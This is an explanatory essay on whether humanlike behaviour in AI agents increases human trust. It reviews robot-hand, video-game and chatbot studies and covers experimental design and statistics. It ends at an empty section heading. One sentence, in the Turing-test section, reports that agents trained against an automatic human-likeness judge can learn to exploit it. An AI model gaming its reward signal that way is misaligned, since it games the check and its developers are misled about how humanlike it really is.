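# Does humanlike behaviour in AI agents increase human trust, and how would that be tested?

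## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Developers of robots, game characters and other AI agents often try to make an agent act the way a person would. One reason they give is that people should be more willing to trust a machine with a task if it does the task in a familiar way. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025), a review of 53 studies, describes humanlike behaviour and appearance as a key strategy for winning users' trust. Whether the strategy works is difficult to test in experiments because "humanlike" and "trust" can each mean several things.

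*Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two simulated robot hands that learned to open a door. One grips the handle, turns it and pulls, and it succeeds in about 93% of attempts. The other presses the handle with the back of the hand while pulling, without ever holding it properly, and it succeeds in about 96%. Which hand would a person trust to open a real door?

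Guo and colleagues did not ask this question, though the gripping hand seems the obvious answer. They write that the unnatural behaviour of many trained agents raises concerns about trustworthiness, and that a robot with humanlike movements can improve safety and trust. But their 19 judges only compared pairs of videos and said which one showed a human or looked more humanlike. The judges did not rate trust and had nothing to lose if a hand failed. That is reasonable for a study of human-likeness, but it leaves the statement about trust as a conjecture. In *Navigates Like Me*, a study of characters that find their way through a video game, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) make the related argument that self-driving vehicles must behave enough like humans for human drivers to anticipate them. Their judges also answered only a question about human-likeness.

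### Learned agents

A learned agent is a system whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The training can use a reward, human examples or both. A reward is a score for how well the agent is doing. In the door task, the score rises as the door opens further, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat movements that raise it. Human examples are recordings of people doing the task.

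Guo and colleagues trained agents of each kind. One that only copied the recorded actions opened the door in 2% of attempts, and one that learned from reward alone opened it in 43%. The backhanded hand learned from both a reward and recordings of people, yet still used a technique that no person would use. Its reward depended on the door and not on the grip. Guo and colleagues produced the gripping hand with a method they call Macro Action Quantization (MAQ), which confines an agent to short sequences of movement learned from the recordings.

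The two hands are nearly a matched pair, meaning two agents that have about the same task success but differ in how humanlike their behaviour is. However, the backhanded hand opens the door faster than the gripping hand, so a person who preferred the gripping hand might only be showing a preference for slower machines.

### Behaviour, cue and label

Humanlike behaviour means acting in a way that observers recognise as how a person would do the task, such as gripping a door handle before turning it. A humanlike cue is a feature that developers add to an agent without changing how it does the task, such as a name, voice or face. Skin and fingernails on a robot hand that opens a door backhanded would be a cue, since the hand would still open the door the same way. The label is what the experimenter tells participants about who is acting, "a human" or "an AI", and it can be false.

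All three can lead to anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to a non-human agent, but they are separate treatments, and an effect of one is weak evidence for an effect of another. *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) changed only the label. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could delegate control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both conditions, so its behaviour can't explain any difference between them. Trust fell quickly in both conditions when the controller's performance declined, but the decision to delegate followed trust more closely when participants thought they were dealing with a machine.

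An experiment by Natarajan and Gombolay (2020), which Alipour and colleagues cite as evidence that humanlike features raise trust, is harder to interpret. Participants took a timed maths quiz with hints from a robot. The robots came in four models, physical or virtual, and also differed in behaviour: one was always correct, one apologised for its mistakes, one blamed the user and one was indifferent. "Humanlike features" here covers both the robot's body and its behaviour, and neither is much help in deciding how to train a hand to open a door.

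### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to risk a loss because they expect the agent to do what they need. Someone who watches a video of the gripping hand and finds it pleasant is not yet trusting it, because they lose nothing if it fails.

This definition is close to one that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed in 1995 for trust between people. In the standard account for machines, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish beliefs about a machine, the attitude that grows out of them, the intention that follows, and the resulting behaviour. They define trust as the attitude, which comes before the intention. It is an expectation that the agent will help with one's goals when the result is uncertain and one could be harmed. *Trust Us* compares the two definitions and connects them by proposing that a person weighs this attitude against the perceived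 risk, which determines their willingness to go ahead. So the same good opinion of the gripping hand might be enough for someone to let it open a cupboard, but not a door with a child behind it. An experiment that measures only opinions will miss this difference in willingness.

Reliance is what a person does with the agent, such as delegating to it, following its advice or not intervening. Lee and See distinguish reliance from trust because reliance also depends on other things. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on. Self-confidence also affects reliance, since people who are sure of their own skill tend to keep manual control of a system they distrust.

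Trustworthiness is how far the agent will do what the person needs, whatever the person believes. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explanations for AI systems, also treats trust as a state of the user and trustworthiness as a property of the system. A more humanlike agent can be much less trustworthy. When Guo and colleagues applied the same two training methods to hammering a nail, the humanlike hand succeeded in 56% of attempts. The other hand succeeded in 100%, using a single violent blow that judges found unlike a human. Part of the gap came from a time limit that penalised slow movement, but even with more than twice the time, the humanlike hand reached only 72%.

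Calibrated trust is high where the agent will perform well and low where it will not. In Lee and See's example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who trusted automation too little and rejected controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See distinguish the overall level of trust from its resolution, which is how finely trust varies with capability. Someone who trusts the humanlike hand moderately at every task may have about the right level of trust on average and still misjudge how far to trust it with the door and the nail.

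*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) treats trust as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If the two hands open the door equally often and people trust the gripping one more, a difference in success at that door cannot explain the extra trust. The extra trust could still help by offsetting an unreasonable suspicion of machines. Or the grip might be evidence of how the hand would perform in situations nobody has tried yet, such as a stiff lock or a door that somebody is pushing from the other side. A defender of the claim should probably make this second argument, which an experimenter can test by giving both hands a stiff lock.

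### The chain from behaviour to outcome

With these terms, "people will trust an agent more if it acts like a person" becomes part of a longer chain:

behaviour → perceived human-likeness → trust → reliance → outcome

Each arrow needs its own evidence.

1. **Behaviour to perceived human-likeness.** Do observers notice that one hand moves more like a person? The measurement that confirms it is a manipulation check. Guo and colleagues have this evidence for the door.
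2. **Perceived human-likeness to trust.** Are people who see the difference more willing to risk something on the gripping hand? Speed and smoothness could also raise trust without any thought of human-likeness, so a test has to hold them constant or measure them.
3. **Trust to reliance.** Do people who report more trust actually hand over the task? Alipour and colleagues describe an experiment by Kulms and Kopp (2019) in which participants reported more trust in an agent that appeared more human, while their use of its advice depended on how good the advice was.
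4. **Reliance to outcome.** Is the person better off for having relied on the agent? This depends on trustworthiness, and more reliance on a bad agent makes things worse.

Effects shrink along such a chain. In a hypothetical case with linear relations and no other paths, each of the first three links might have a standardised strength of 0.5, meaning that a change of one standard deviation at one end goes with a change of half a standard deviation at the other. The effect of behaviour on reliance would then be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. An experiment large enough to show that people see the difference between the hands may therefore be far too small to show that the difference affects their reliance.

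The effect of a familiar grip on trust could also grow over time, because, as Lee and See point out, people mostly learn what a machine can do by relying on it. A person with slightly higher initial trust may switch the machine on, see it work and trust it more, while another person never tries it. Even if the grip affects only that first decision, it could matter more after a month than in the first five minutes, which a single session would not show.

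### Why humanlike behaviour might raise trust

The simplest argument for the claim is that humanlike behaviour is easier to predict. A person who sees fingers close around a handle knows what comes next, because they would do the same thing. Some of the judges in the study by Milani and colleagues reasoned this way, comparing how the game characters played with how they play themselves. Predictability matters for trust in older kinds of automation. In research that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large fault with a constant error. They also report that operators can lose trust in a machine that performs well if it doesn't do what they expect, and the backhanded hand fits that description.

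The argument supports a link between predictability and trust, though, and acting like a person is only one way to be predictable. In the same literature, operators relied on faulty automation when they knew about the fault in advance. Someone who had watched the backhanded hand open fifty doors could presumably predict what it would do. If people trust the gripping hand more only because they can predict it, its advantage should fade with practice.

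A different argument is that people credit a humanlike agent with a competent mind. Alipour and colleagues trace it to research on computers as social actors, which found that users apply social norms and expectations to systems that seem human. Lee and See's account suggests how this could apply to a grip. They say people base trust on three kinds of information: performance (what the machine does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why it exists). People infer one from another, so someone who sees a careful grip may conclude that the hand "knows" about handles and is "trying" not to break this one. The resulting trust could last, because in relationships between people, trust based on an understanding of motives is less fragile than trust based on reliability alone.

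It could also be a mistake. Lee and See describe automation as having no intentions of its own, only those its designers built in, and they advise designers to evaluate any anthropomorphising carefully in case it creates false expectations. Much of the evidence for the social response also comes from speech and appearance, and a hand that opens doors gives people much less to respond to than a voice does.

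### Why it might not

Alipour and colleagues report the concern that very humanlike agents lead people to expect human abilities in general, and that trust drops when the agent falls short. If so, people should trust the gripping hand more than the backhanded hand at first, but lose more trust in it the first time it fumbles. An experiment in which neither hand ever fails would detect the initial advantage but not the later drop in trust.

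The best-known objection is the uncanny valley, a hypothesis that the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. According to Mori, people feel more affinity for a robot as it becomes more humanlike, until it is almost human. Affinity then drops sharply into eeriness and recovers only when the robot is nearly indistinguishable from a person. If eeriness lowers trust, people could trust a robot with a slightly wrong human grip less than one with an obviously mechanical grip.

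According to Alipour and colleagues, many studies report that uncanniness undermines trust, others find no significant effect, and several did not produce an uncanny valley and so could not measure its effect on trust. Most of the 53 studies used still images or hypothetical scenarios, so they provide only weak evidence about movement. The uncanny valley hypothesis is also hard to test. One set of criteria they cite requires at least five levels of human-likeness, independent ratings of how humanlike each level looks, a direct measure of eeriness, and a dip in the upper half of the scale; a more lenient set accepts three levels. A comparison of two robot hands cannot show a valley under either set, because two points can only form a line.

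People may also associate "humanlike" with "careless". Milani and colleagues found that judges who were worse at picking out the human player more often cited smooth movement as a sign of the machine, apparently because they assumed that an AI moves more perfectly than a person. Another judge took a bump against a wall as a sign of a human who had briefly looked away. Someone with these beliefs could agree that the gripping hand is more humanlike and trust it less for that reason. What people say about machines may also differ from what they do here. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) in which participants said they preferred automated aids but were less likely to use them than human aids.

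An older result is perhaps the hardest to reconcile with the prediction argument. In an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993), which Lee and See also describe, the automation's performance was based on the participants' own behaviour and was exactly as good as theirs, yet they had more confidence in themselves than in the automation. This counts against familiarity as a source of trust only if the participants could recognise the automation's behaviour as their own, which is a question about the first link in the chain.

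## Building a humanlike agent and checking that people see the difference

An experiment on humanlike behaviour and trust needs a matched pair of agents, one humanlike and one not. Ordinary training rarely produces the humanlike agent, so an experimenter has to build it deliberately, make sure it still does the job well, and then test whether people notice the difference.

### Copying people, penalising oddities or restricting the choices

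The most direct method is to copy people. In behavioural cloning, developers train an agent to predict which action a person took in each recorded situation, regardless of whether the action worked. The cloned hand that Guo and colleagues trained almost never opened the door, and its movements weren't very humanlike either. They scored 0.18 on a scale where 0 means no closer to human recordings than random movement and 1 means as close as people are. A likely reason is that small errors carry the hand into positions that no recording covers. Guo and colleagues had just 25 recordings of each task and used 22 of them for training.

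Developers can also keep the original reward and subtract points for unnatural behaviour. Milani and colleagues did this for a character that runs to a target in a video game. The original reward gave points for approaching and reaching the target, and subtracted a few for taking time and more for falling off the map. Agents trained on it reached the target reliably, but they swung the camera wildly, ran into walls and sometimes moved unnaturally slowly. The researchers added a penalty for each fault. An agent lost 0.05 points for hitting a wall, compared with the 1 point it earned for reaching the target. They also let the new agent turn by smaller angles, which raised the number of possible actions from 8 to 14, so the penalties may not fully explain its smoother movement.

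To use penalties, a designer has to notice each fault and decide how heavily to penalise it. A designer who had never seen a robot open a door with the back of its hand would probably not think to penalise that. Penalties can also change more than human-likeness. A character that hits fewer walls looks more careful as well as more human, and people might trust it for being careful.

MAQ, the method behind the gripping hand, needs no list of faults, because the agent can only choose among movements learned from people.

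### How Macro Action Quantization works

Guo and colleagues start by cutting the human recordings into short segments. A window slides along each recording. At every moment $t$ it captures the state $s_t$, which includes the positions of the hand and the door, and the next $H$ actions:

$$m_t = (a_t, a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_{t+H-1})$$

They call $m_t$ a macro action. For the gripping hand, $H$ is 9.

The next step compresses all these segments into a small codebook. One neural network, the encoder, turns a state and its macro action into a list of numbers, $e$. The program looks up the nearest entry in the codebook, $e_k$. A second network, the decoder, takes that entry and the state and tries to reconstruct the original nine actions. If $\widetilde{m}$ is the reconstruction, training adjusts both networks and the codebook to reduce the loss

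$$\mathcal{L} = \|m-\widetilde{m}\|^2 + \|\mathrm{sg}[e]-e_k\|^2 + \beta\,\|e-\mathrm{sg}[e_k]\|^2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second pulls the codebook entry towards the encoder's output, and the third pulls the encoder's output towards the entry. In each of these two, sg ("stop gradient") marks the quantity that training holds fixed. Guo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25, so the third term pulls less strongly than the second.

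The codebook for the gripping hand has 16 entries, far fewer than the billion nine-step sequences available to an agent with only ten possible actions per step. The decoder also receives the state, so the same entry might close the fingers when the hand is at the handle and do something else when it is further away.

After that, the agent learns by trial and error in the usual way, except that it now chooses among 16 entries instead of controlling each joint at each step. Its policy, the part that makes the choices, takes in the state and assigns a probability to every entry. The program samples one, the decoder turns it into nine actions, and the hand carries out all nine before choosing again. Training steers the policy towards the macro action with the highest expected reward:

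$$m_t^* = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{t+H-1} \,\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of humanlike macro actions, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ when the hand starts from state $s_t$ and carries out $m$. The factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, so later rewards count slightly less. The formula covers one segment, though the learning algorithms that Guo and colleagues use also include reward from later in the attempt. MAQ restricts how the hand moves but keeps the same reward, so the hand's goal doesn't change, which matters for the question of hidden objectives.

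Lengthening segments from one action to nine raised the state similarity score from 0.46 to 0.56 and the success rate from 25% to 52%, averaged over Guo and colleagues' four tasks. However, the hand can't react to anything until its current segment ends, and with nine actions per segment it makes only about 22 decisions in a 200-step attempt. If somebody pushed the door from the other side in the middle of a segment, the gripping hand would finish the planned movement first, while the backhanded hand could adjust at the next step. The hand that looks more human could therefore react less like a person when something unexpected happens, though nobody seems to have tested this.

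The method also depends heavily on the recordings. Success at the door fell from 93% to 3% when Guo and colleagues used only the quarter of the recordings with the lowest reward, and to 48% when they used a random quarter.

In *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*, Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) added a second level to the codebook. Their method, HiMAQ, matches each segment to one of 64 fine-grained entries, then matches that entry to one of 16 coarser ones. The policy chooses among the 64, and the decoder uses the 16. They argue that a single-level codebook loses small variations within a movement, such as the final alignment of the fingers before a grasp. Adding the second level raised average success from 52% to 61% and average state similarity from 0.56 to 0.62.

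### Measuring similarity to human recordings

Before asking for people's opinions, Guo and colleagues compared the agents' movements with the three human recordings of each task that they had kept out of training. They used dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches or compresses parts of each sequence to find the best alignment. A moment-by-moment comparison would be misleading because a person who paused briefly at the start would be out of step for the rest of the recording.

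Suppose a person's hand passes through positions 0, 0, 1, 2 and an agent's hand through 0, 1, 2, 2. Moment by moment they differ by 1 at the second step and by 1 at the third, for a total distance of 2. DTW can pair one moment in a sequence with several in the other, as long as the order stays the same. It pairs both of the person's 0s with the agent's single 0, and the person's 2 with both of the agent's 2s, which gives a distance of 0. For sequences $x$ and $y$, the standard calculation builds up the smallest total distance step by step:

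$$D(i,j) = d(x_i,y_j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

Raw distances mean little by themselves, so Guo and colleagues convert them into a normalised score:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{agent}} - d_{\text{human}}}{d_{\text{random}} - d_{\text{human}}}$$

All three distances are measured from the held-out human recordings. The agent's distance is to its own attempts, the human distance is between the recordings themselves, and the random distance is to the attempts of an agent that acts at random. For the sequence of states at the door, the human distance was 193 and the random distance was 644. The gripping hand's distance was 302, so its similarity is 1 − (302 − 193)/(644 − 193) = 0.76. The backhanded hand's distance was 673, which gives a similarity of −0.06, so by this measure its attempts are slightly less humanlike than random movement.

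Even people would probably not score 1. Guo and colleagues also list a distance of 285 for the training recordings, which are all human, and that distance gives a score of 0.80. This may be because there are only three held-out recordings. If the human distance includes each recording's comparison with itself, a third of the comparisons are zero, which makes the human standard too strict. In that case, a new set of human recordings would score about 0.76.

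Guo and colleagues also applied DTW to actions, meaning the commands to the hand without the door. The backhanded hand scored 0.28 and the gripping hand 0.91. Their other measure, the Wasserstein distance, compares how often each state or action occurs, regardless of order. For states, the results were similar: −0.14 for the backhanded hand and 0.71 for the gripping hand.

These scores support the claim that the two hands move differently, but they may not reflect differences that people would notice. DTW, for example, is largely insensitive to pace, which is one of the differences between the two hands. The scores also measure how close a movement is to particular recordings, which people made by controlling the simulated hand remotely. Luqman and colleagues report that one judge mistook a real person's clip for a machine's because the hand overshot its target and corrected itself twice.

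### Matching the agents on success

The two agents need to succeed equally often, because success is a good reason to trust an agent. If the humanlike agent succeeds more often, people may trust it more for that reason alone. If it succeeds less often, its lower success rate could hide a real effect of human-likeness.

Both hands learned with RLPD, a method that takes half of its training examples from human recordings and half from the agent's own attempts. The backhanded hand is RLPD alone and the gripping hand is MAQ with RLPD. The results for the four tasks show how rarely a usable pair turns up:

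| Task | RLPD: success / state similarity | MAQ+RLPD | HiMAQ+RLPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | 0.96 / −0.06 | 0.93 / 0.76 | 0.96 / 0.83 |
| Hammering a nail | 1.00 / −0.03 | 0.56 / 0.68 | 0.62 / 0.67 |
| Twirling a pen | 0.62 / 0.48 | 0.42 / 0.54 | 0.64 / 0.61 |
| Moving a ball | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.27 | 0.23 / 0.37 |

The door task gives a usable matched pair of agents. Their success rates differ by three percentage points, which is less than the spread between training runs, while similarity to humans goes from worse than random to nearly human. On the hammer task, similarity rises by almost as much but success falls by nearly half, so an experimenter couldn't tell whether human-likeness or competence had changed people's trust.

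On the pen task, HiMAQ and RLPD have similar success rates (64% and 62%), but the ordinary agent already moves in a fairly humanlike way, so there is little difference for people to notice. Success rates are also close on the ball task, but each agent fails in at least three out of four attempts, so it is hard to see why anyone would trust either.

HiMAQ gives the closest match on the door task, but Luqman and colleagues took the figures for the ordinary agents from the earlier paper. When they trained those agents themselves, the results were slightly worse. Anyone who wants to use this pair of agents should first train and test both in the same setup.

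Even a three-point gap in success rate can matter. Someone who watches ten random attempts has a 34% chance of seeing at least one failure if the hand succeeds 96% of the time, and a 52% chance if it succeeds 93% of the time. If one failure is enough to damage trust, this difference could affect how much each group trusts the hand it watched. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing clips so that everyone sees the same number of successes and failures.

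Failures also affect whether people see an agent as human. Judges in Guo and colleagues' study often said they had rated a hand "least human-like" because it failed the task or couldn't lift the hammer. So if the agents differ in success, a check of human-likeness may partly measure competence.

Milani and colleagues matched the agents in their video game on time to reach the target, which was about 12 seconds for all of them by the end of training. This controls for both speed and success, but the penalties were meant to reduce collisions, so the agents probably still differed in how safely they moved. The two hands at the door still differ in speed. An experimenter could train the backhanded one with a penalty for moving fast, or show a third hand that grips the handle and moves quickly.

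### Asking people which one is human

The usual way to check that people see the difference is a forced-choice human-likeness test. A judge watches two clips and must say which shows a human, or which looks more humanlike. Researchers often call this a Turing test, although Turing's judges could also question the candidates.

Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, ran the test with 60 Microsoft employees and the same video game that Milani and colleagues later used. Each judge saw six pairs of clips showing a human player and an agent, and four pairs showing two different agents. The symbolic agent received only a few numbers, such as its position and the direction of the target, while the hybrid agent also received a coarse depth image of the scene. Judges picked out the human in 84% of the pairs with the hybrid agent and 77% of those with the symbolic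 agent.

Much of the work went into removing clues unrelated to navigation. Human players had to stop the recording by hand, so their clips ended with the character standing still for a few seconds, which a judge could have used to identify them. Devlin and colleagues cut these endings, hid the computer's name and matched each pair of clips on the location of the target.

The results also raise doubts about treating human-likeness as a fixed property of an agent. When judges compared the two agents directly, they usually found the hybrid agent more humanlike, yet judges also told the hybrid agent apart from a person more easily. The preference for the hybrid agent was 78% among judges who had compared it with humans, but 62% among those who had compared the symbolic agent with humans. Devlin and colleagues had matched the clips in the two groups, so they suspect that judgements depend on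 what else a judge has seen.

Devlin and colleagues also built an automatic judge, a program that learned to tell human clips from agents' clips. The best versions agreed with human judges on 85% of human–agent pairs. All versions did poorly when both clips showed agents, the comparison a matched pair requires. They advise against using the program's score as a training reward, because agents can learn to exploit it.

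Milani and colleagues repeated the test with paid online judges, who each saw six pairs of clips. This time the question was which clip "navigates more like a human would in the real world". The median judge was right in 83% of pairs for both of the older agents and 50% for the agent trained with penalties.

They then sorted 395 of the judges' explanations into categories:

- **Smoothness:** whether the character and camera moved fluidly or in jerks and zigzags.
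- **Goal-directedness:** whether the character seemed to know where it was going.
- **Collision avoidance:** whether it ran into things.
- **Receptivity to the environment:** whether it responded sensibly to its surroundings, for example by collecting items on the way.
- **Self-reference:** whether the judge would have played the same way.
- **Intuition:** a feeling that the judge couldn't tie to anything specific.

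Judges gave the same kinds of reasons for calling a character human and for calling it a machine. Several of the features they mentioned could raise trust directly, which complicates an experiment on trust. People may well prefer a robot that moves smoothly and doesn't hit things even if they never think about whether it resembles a person. An experimenter who wants to test the prediction argument should ask separately about self-reference, the feature most closely related to it.

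### What a result of 39% can support

In the study by Guo and colleagues, judges mistook MAQ+RLPD for the human in 39% of their choices, the highest rate of any agent. The rates were 34% and 32% for the other MAQ agents, 24% for RLPD alone, and 19% for an agent trained purely on reward. If judges could not tell an agent from a person, the rate would be 50%.

How precise is the 39%? Each of the 19 judges saw every agent once in each of the four tasks, next to a human clip. If they all answered every question, that makes 19 × 4 = 76 choices per agent, and 39% corresponds to 30 of them. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, is

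$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat{p}$ = 30/76, $n$ = 76 and $z$ = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs from 29% to 51%.

The interval just includes 50%, so the result doesn't differ significantly from guessing. This doesn't show that people can't tell the agent from a human, because the data are also compatible with a true rate of 29%, which would mean judges pick out the human in 71% of pairs. A small study has a wide interval, so it will often fail to find a difference even when there is one.

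This problem affects the rule that Milani and colleagues use, under which an agent passes if the 95% confidence interval for the judges' median accuracy includes 50%. The fewer judges there are, the easier it is to pass. Their own study was larger, with 92 judges for the new agent, and the interval was exactly 50% to 50%. This apparent precision comes partly from using the median. Each judge saw six pairs, so could only score 0, 17, 33, 50, 67, 83 or 100%. If every judge had a 55% chance of being right on each pair, the median judge would still get three out of six. The agent was certainly much harder to spot than the older ones, but it is less clear whether it was indistinguishable from a human, especially as all the judges saw the same six pairs of clips.

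To show that people can't tell the difference, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher decides in advance which rates are close enough to 50% that the difference doesn't matter, for example 40% to 60%, and then shows that the whole confidence interval fits inside that range. The test usually uses a 90% interval, which for 30 out of 76 is 31% to 49%. Much of that lies below 40%, so the agent fails. Even if an agent's true rate were 50%, a study would need about 215 independent choices to have an 80% chance of passing.

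The 76 choices aren't fully independent, either, since each judge made four of them and some people are better at spotting machines than others. If the correlation between one judge's answers were 0.2, the 76 choices would carry about as much information as 48 independent ones, and the 95% interval would widen to about 27% to 54%. The figure also combines four tasks. The door task alone has only 19 choices, and a result of 7 out of 19 would have a 95% interval from 19% to 59%.

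Luqman and colleagues report that, with 22 judges and 24 pairs each, HiMAQ+RLPD passed for human in 43% of choices, against 37% for MAQ+RLPD. If the pairs were spread evenly over the ten agents, each agent had about 53 choices, and the interval around 43% runs from 31% to 57%. That is far too wide to establish a six-point improvement, and Luqman and colleagues acknowledge that the findings need formal significance testing. The results for the seven agents that appear in both studies differed by no more than two points. Panels this small would normally disagree by more than that, so it isn't clear how much independent confirmation the second study adds.

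The choice of clips also affects these rates. Luqman and colleagues made 25 recordings of each agent on each task, ranked them by success and human-likeness, and showed judges only clips from the top five. The comparison between agents is fair because every agent's clips were chosen this way. But in a trust experiment where people see typical attempts, the agent would probably look less human than 43% suggests. The Devlin and Milani teams avoided this problem by drawing their clips at random.

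MAQ+RLPD looks closer to human in the ranking test, in which judges compared agents with one another as well as with humans. However, win rates in this test depend on which agents are included. In the study by Guo and colleagues, human clips won 74% of their comparisons and MAQ+RLPD won 71%. Many of these wins came against weak agents. When Luqman and colleagues ran a ranking test with only humans, MAQ agents and HiMAQ agents, MAQ+RLPD won 48% of its comparisons while humans won 71%.

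A trust experiment needs two agents that people perceive as different, but neither has to pass for human. The relevant comparison is between 39% for MAQ+RLPD and 24% for RLPD alone, a gap of about 16 points before rounding. If the choices are independent, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 30 points. So judges probably see a difference, but its size is very uncertain. A better check would show judges the two hands side by side, on the door task only, using the same clips as the trust experiment.

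One weakness of side-by-side clips is that they make differences easy to notice. A participant who watches only one hand has nothing to compare it with and may not think about its grip. If each participant in the trust experiment will see only one agent, people in the manipulation check should also rate only one.

### When the agent talks

It is much harder to change human-likeness without changing anything else in an agent that talks than in a robot hand, whose grip can change without making it any friendlier. León-Domínguez, Flores-Flores and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Agents with Prompts Designed for High Agreeableness*, wrote three sets of instructions for GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI. Each described a young person from Monterrey, Mexico, with a life story and local slang. The instructions differed in agreeableness, the personality trait that covers kindness, trust and cooperation.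 The researchers set its level using scores on items from a personality questionnaire.

In the experiment, 102 students chatted by text with all three agents for five minutes each and said after each chat whether they had been talking to a human or a machine. They judged the disagreeable agent to be human in 52.0% of chats, the neutral one in 56.9% and the agreeable one in 63.7%. The paper's title claims that agreeableness makes an agent more likely to be mistaken for a human, but the three rates don't differ significantly (p = 0.233).

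Stronger evidence came from asking each student at the end which agent had seemed most human. The agreeable agent received 49 votes, the disagreeable one 30 and the neutral one 23. If all three had been equally convincing, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.5% of the time. Agreeableness can't be the whole explanation, though, because the disagreeable agent got more votes than the neutral one.

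The 63.7% isn't comparable with the 39% for the robot hand. The students judged one conversation at a time, and none of the conversations was with a person, so somebody who answered "human" every time would have produced a rate of 100%. Without human partners, we can't know how often these students would have recognised a real person, so no rate, including 50%, marks the point at which they couldn't tell the difference.

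The preliminary study, in which 50 other participants helped to select the agents, produced the more important result for research on trust. These participants gave the agreeable agent the highest trust ratings and the disagreeable one the lowest. The instructions that made the agent seem most human also made it nicer, and people have good reason to trust someone kind and cooperative. If a company made its chatbot more humanlike in this way and users trusted it more, the company would learn very little about whether human-likeness itself increased their trust.

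The manipulation of agreeableness also had problems. According to the published settings, the agreeable agent scored 4 out of 5 on "tends to find fault with others" and on being cold and aloof, while the disagreeable agent scored 1 on both, which is the reverse of what the trait requires. León-Domínguez and colleagues also report two different sets of agreeableness ratings from the preliminary study, and in one of them the neutral and agreeable agents are almost equal, at 4.0 and 4.12. Manipulation checks are as necessary for the variables an experimenter wants to hold constant as for the one they want to change.

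The students' explanations suggest some ways to separate humanlikeness from agreeableness. Some students mentioned empathy or a conversation that felt like talking to friends, both closely tied to agreeableness. Others mentioned spelling mistakes, slang, and pauses that made sense given the answer. An experimenter could add these to a rude agent as easily as to a kind one. The pauses were partly real because a researcher in another room typed each of the agent's replies by hand.

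Spelling mistakes and pauses are humanlike cues rather than humanlike behaviour, because they don't change the content of the agent's answers. Humanlike behaviour in a conversation would be something like asking what the person means before giving advice, which is also considerate. One way to separate human-likeness from considerateness is to build four agents, a humanlike and a mechanical version of both a warm agent and a curt one, and have separate judges rate each for human-likeness and agreeableness. If the judges also rate the humanlike versions as more agreeable, the experimenter should rewrite them before measuring anyone's trust.

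## Measuring trust in an agent

Once judges agree that the gripping hand moves more like a person than the backhanded one, an experimenter can test whether people also trust it more by asking them, watching how they interact with each hand, or recording how their bodies react. These methods often give different results, partly because they don't measure the same thing.

### Questionnaires

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. The most common one is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate statements about "the system" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust ratings,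 so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all twelve.

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) explains where the statements came from. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped choose 96 words related to trust, and 120 participants then rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. The two sets of ratings were strongly negatively correlated (about −0.95), so the researchers concluded that trust and distrust are opposites. But words can be opposites even if the attitudes they describe can coexist. For example, someone could find the backhanded hand dependable and still be wary of it.

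Scharowski and colleagues tested whether trust and distrust are separate attitudes. They showed 1,485 people a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot, one of which worked while the other failed. When the car failed, it seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and when the chatbot failed, it claimed that the sky was brown. A statistical model with one underlying attitude fitted people's ratings poorly. A model with separate trust and distrust fitted better, though it still missed one of the usual standards for a good fit. They therefore recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two groups of questionnaire items, but they point out that this may just be because people respond differently to negatively worded statements.

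Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of questionnaires for human–robot interaction, gave the scale 46% on their checklist. The original paper didn't define trust or test the finished scale's reliability and validity, and it is unclear whether anyone tested the full statements, rather than single words, before publication. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that responses skew towards positive ratings. A skew that affects ratings of both hands equally wouldn't create a false difference between them, but it could hide a real one if most ratings were already near the top.

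The item "I am familiar with the system", which counts towards trust, is probably the most troublesome for research on humanlike behaviour. If the gripping hand feels familiar because people grip handles the same way, its trust score rises even when nobody is more willing to rely on it. The graduate students had rated familiarity as unrelated to trust, but Jian and colleagues kept the word because earlier questionnaires included it. In McGrath and colleagues' data, this item also fits least well with the rest of the scale. Experimenters who use the scale should check whether their result holds without it.

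### Reliability and validity

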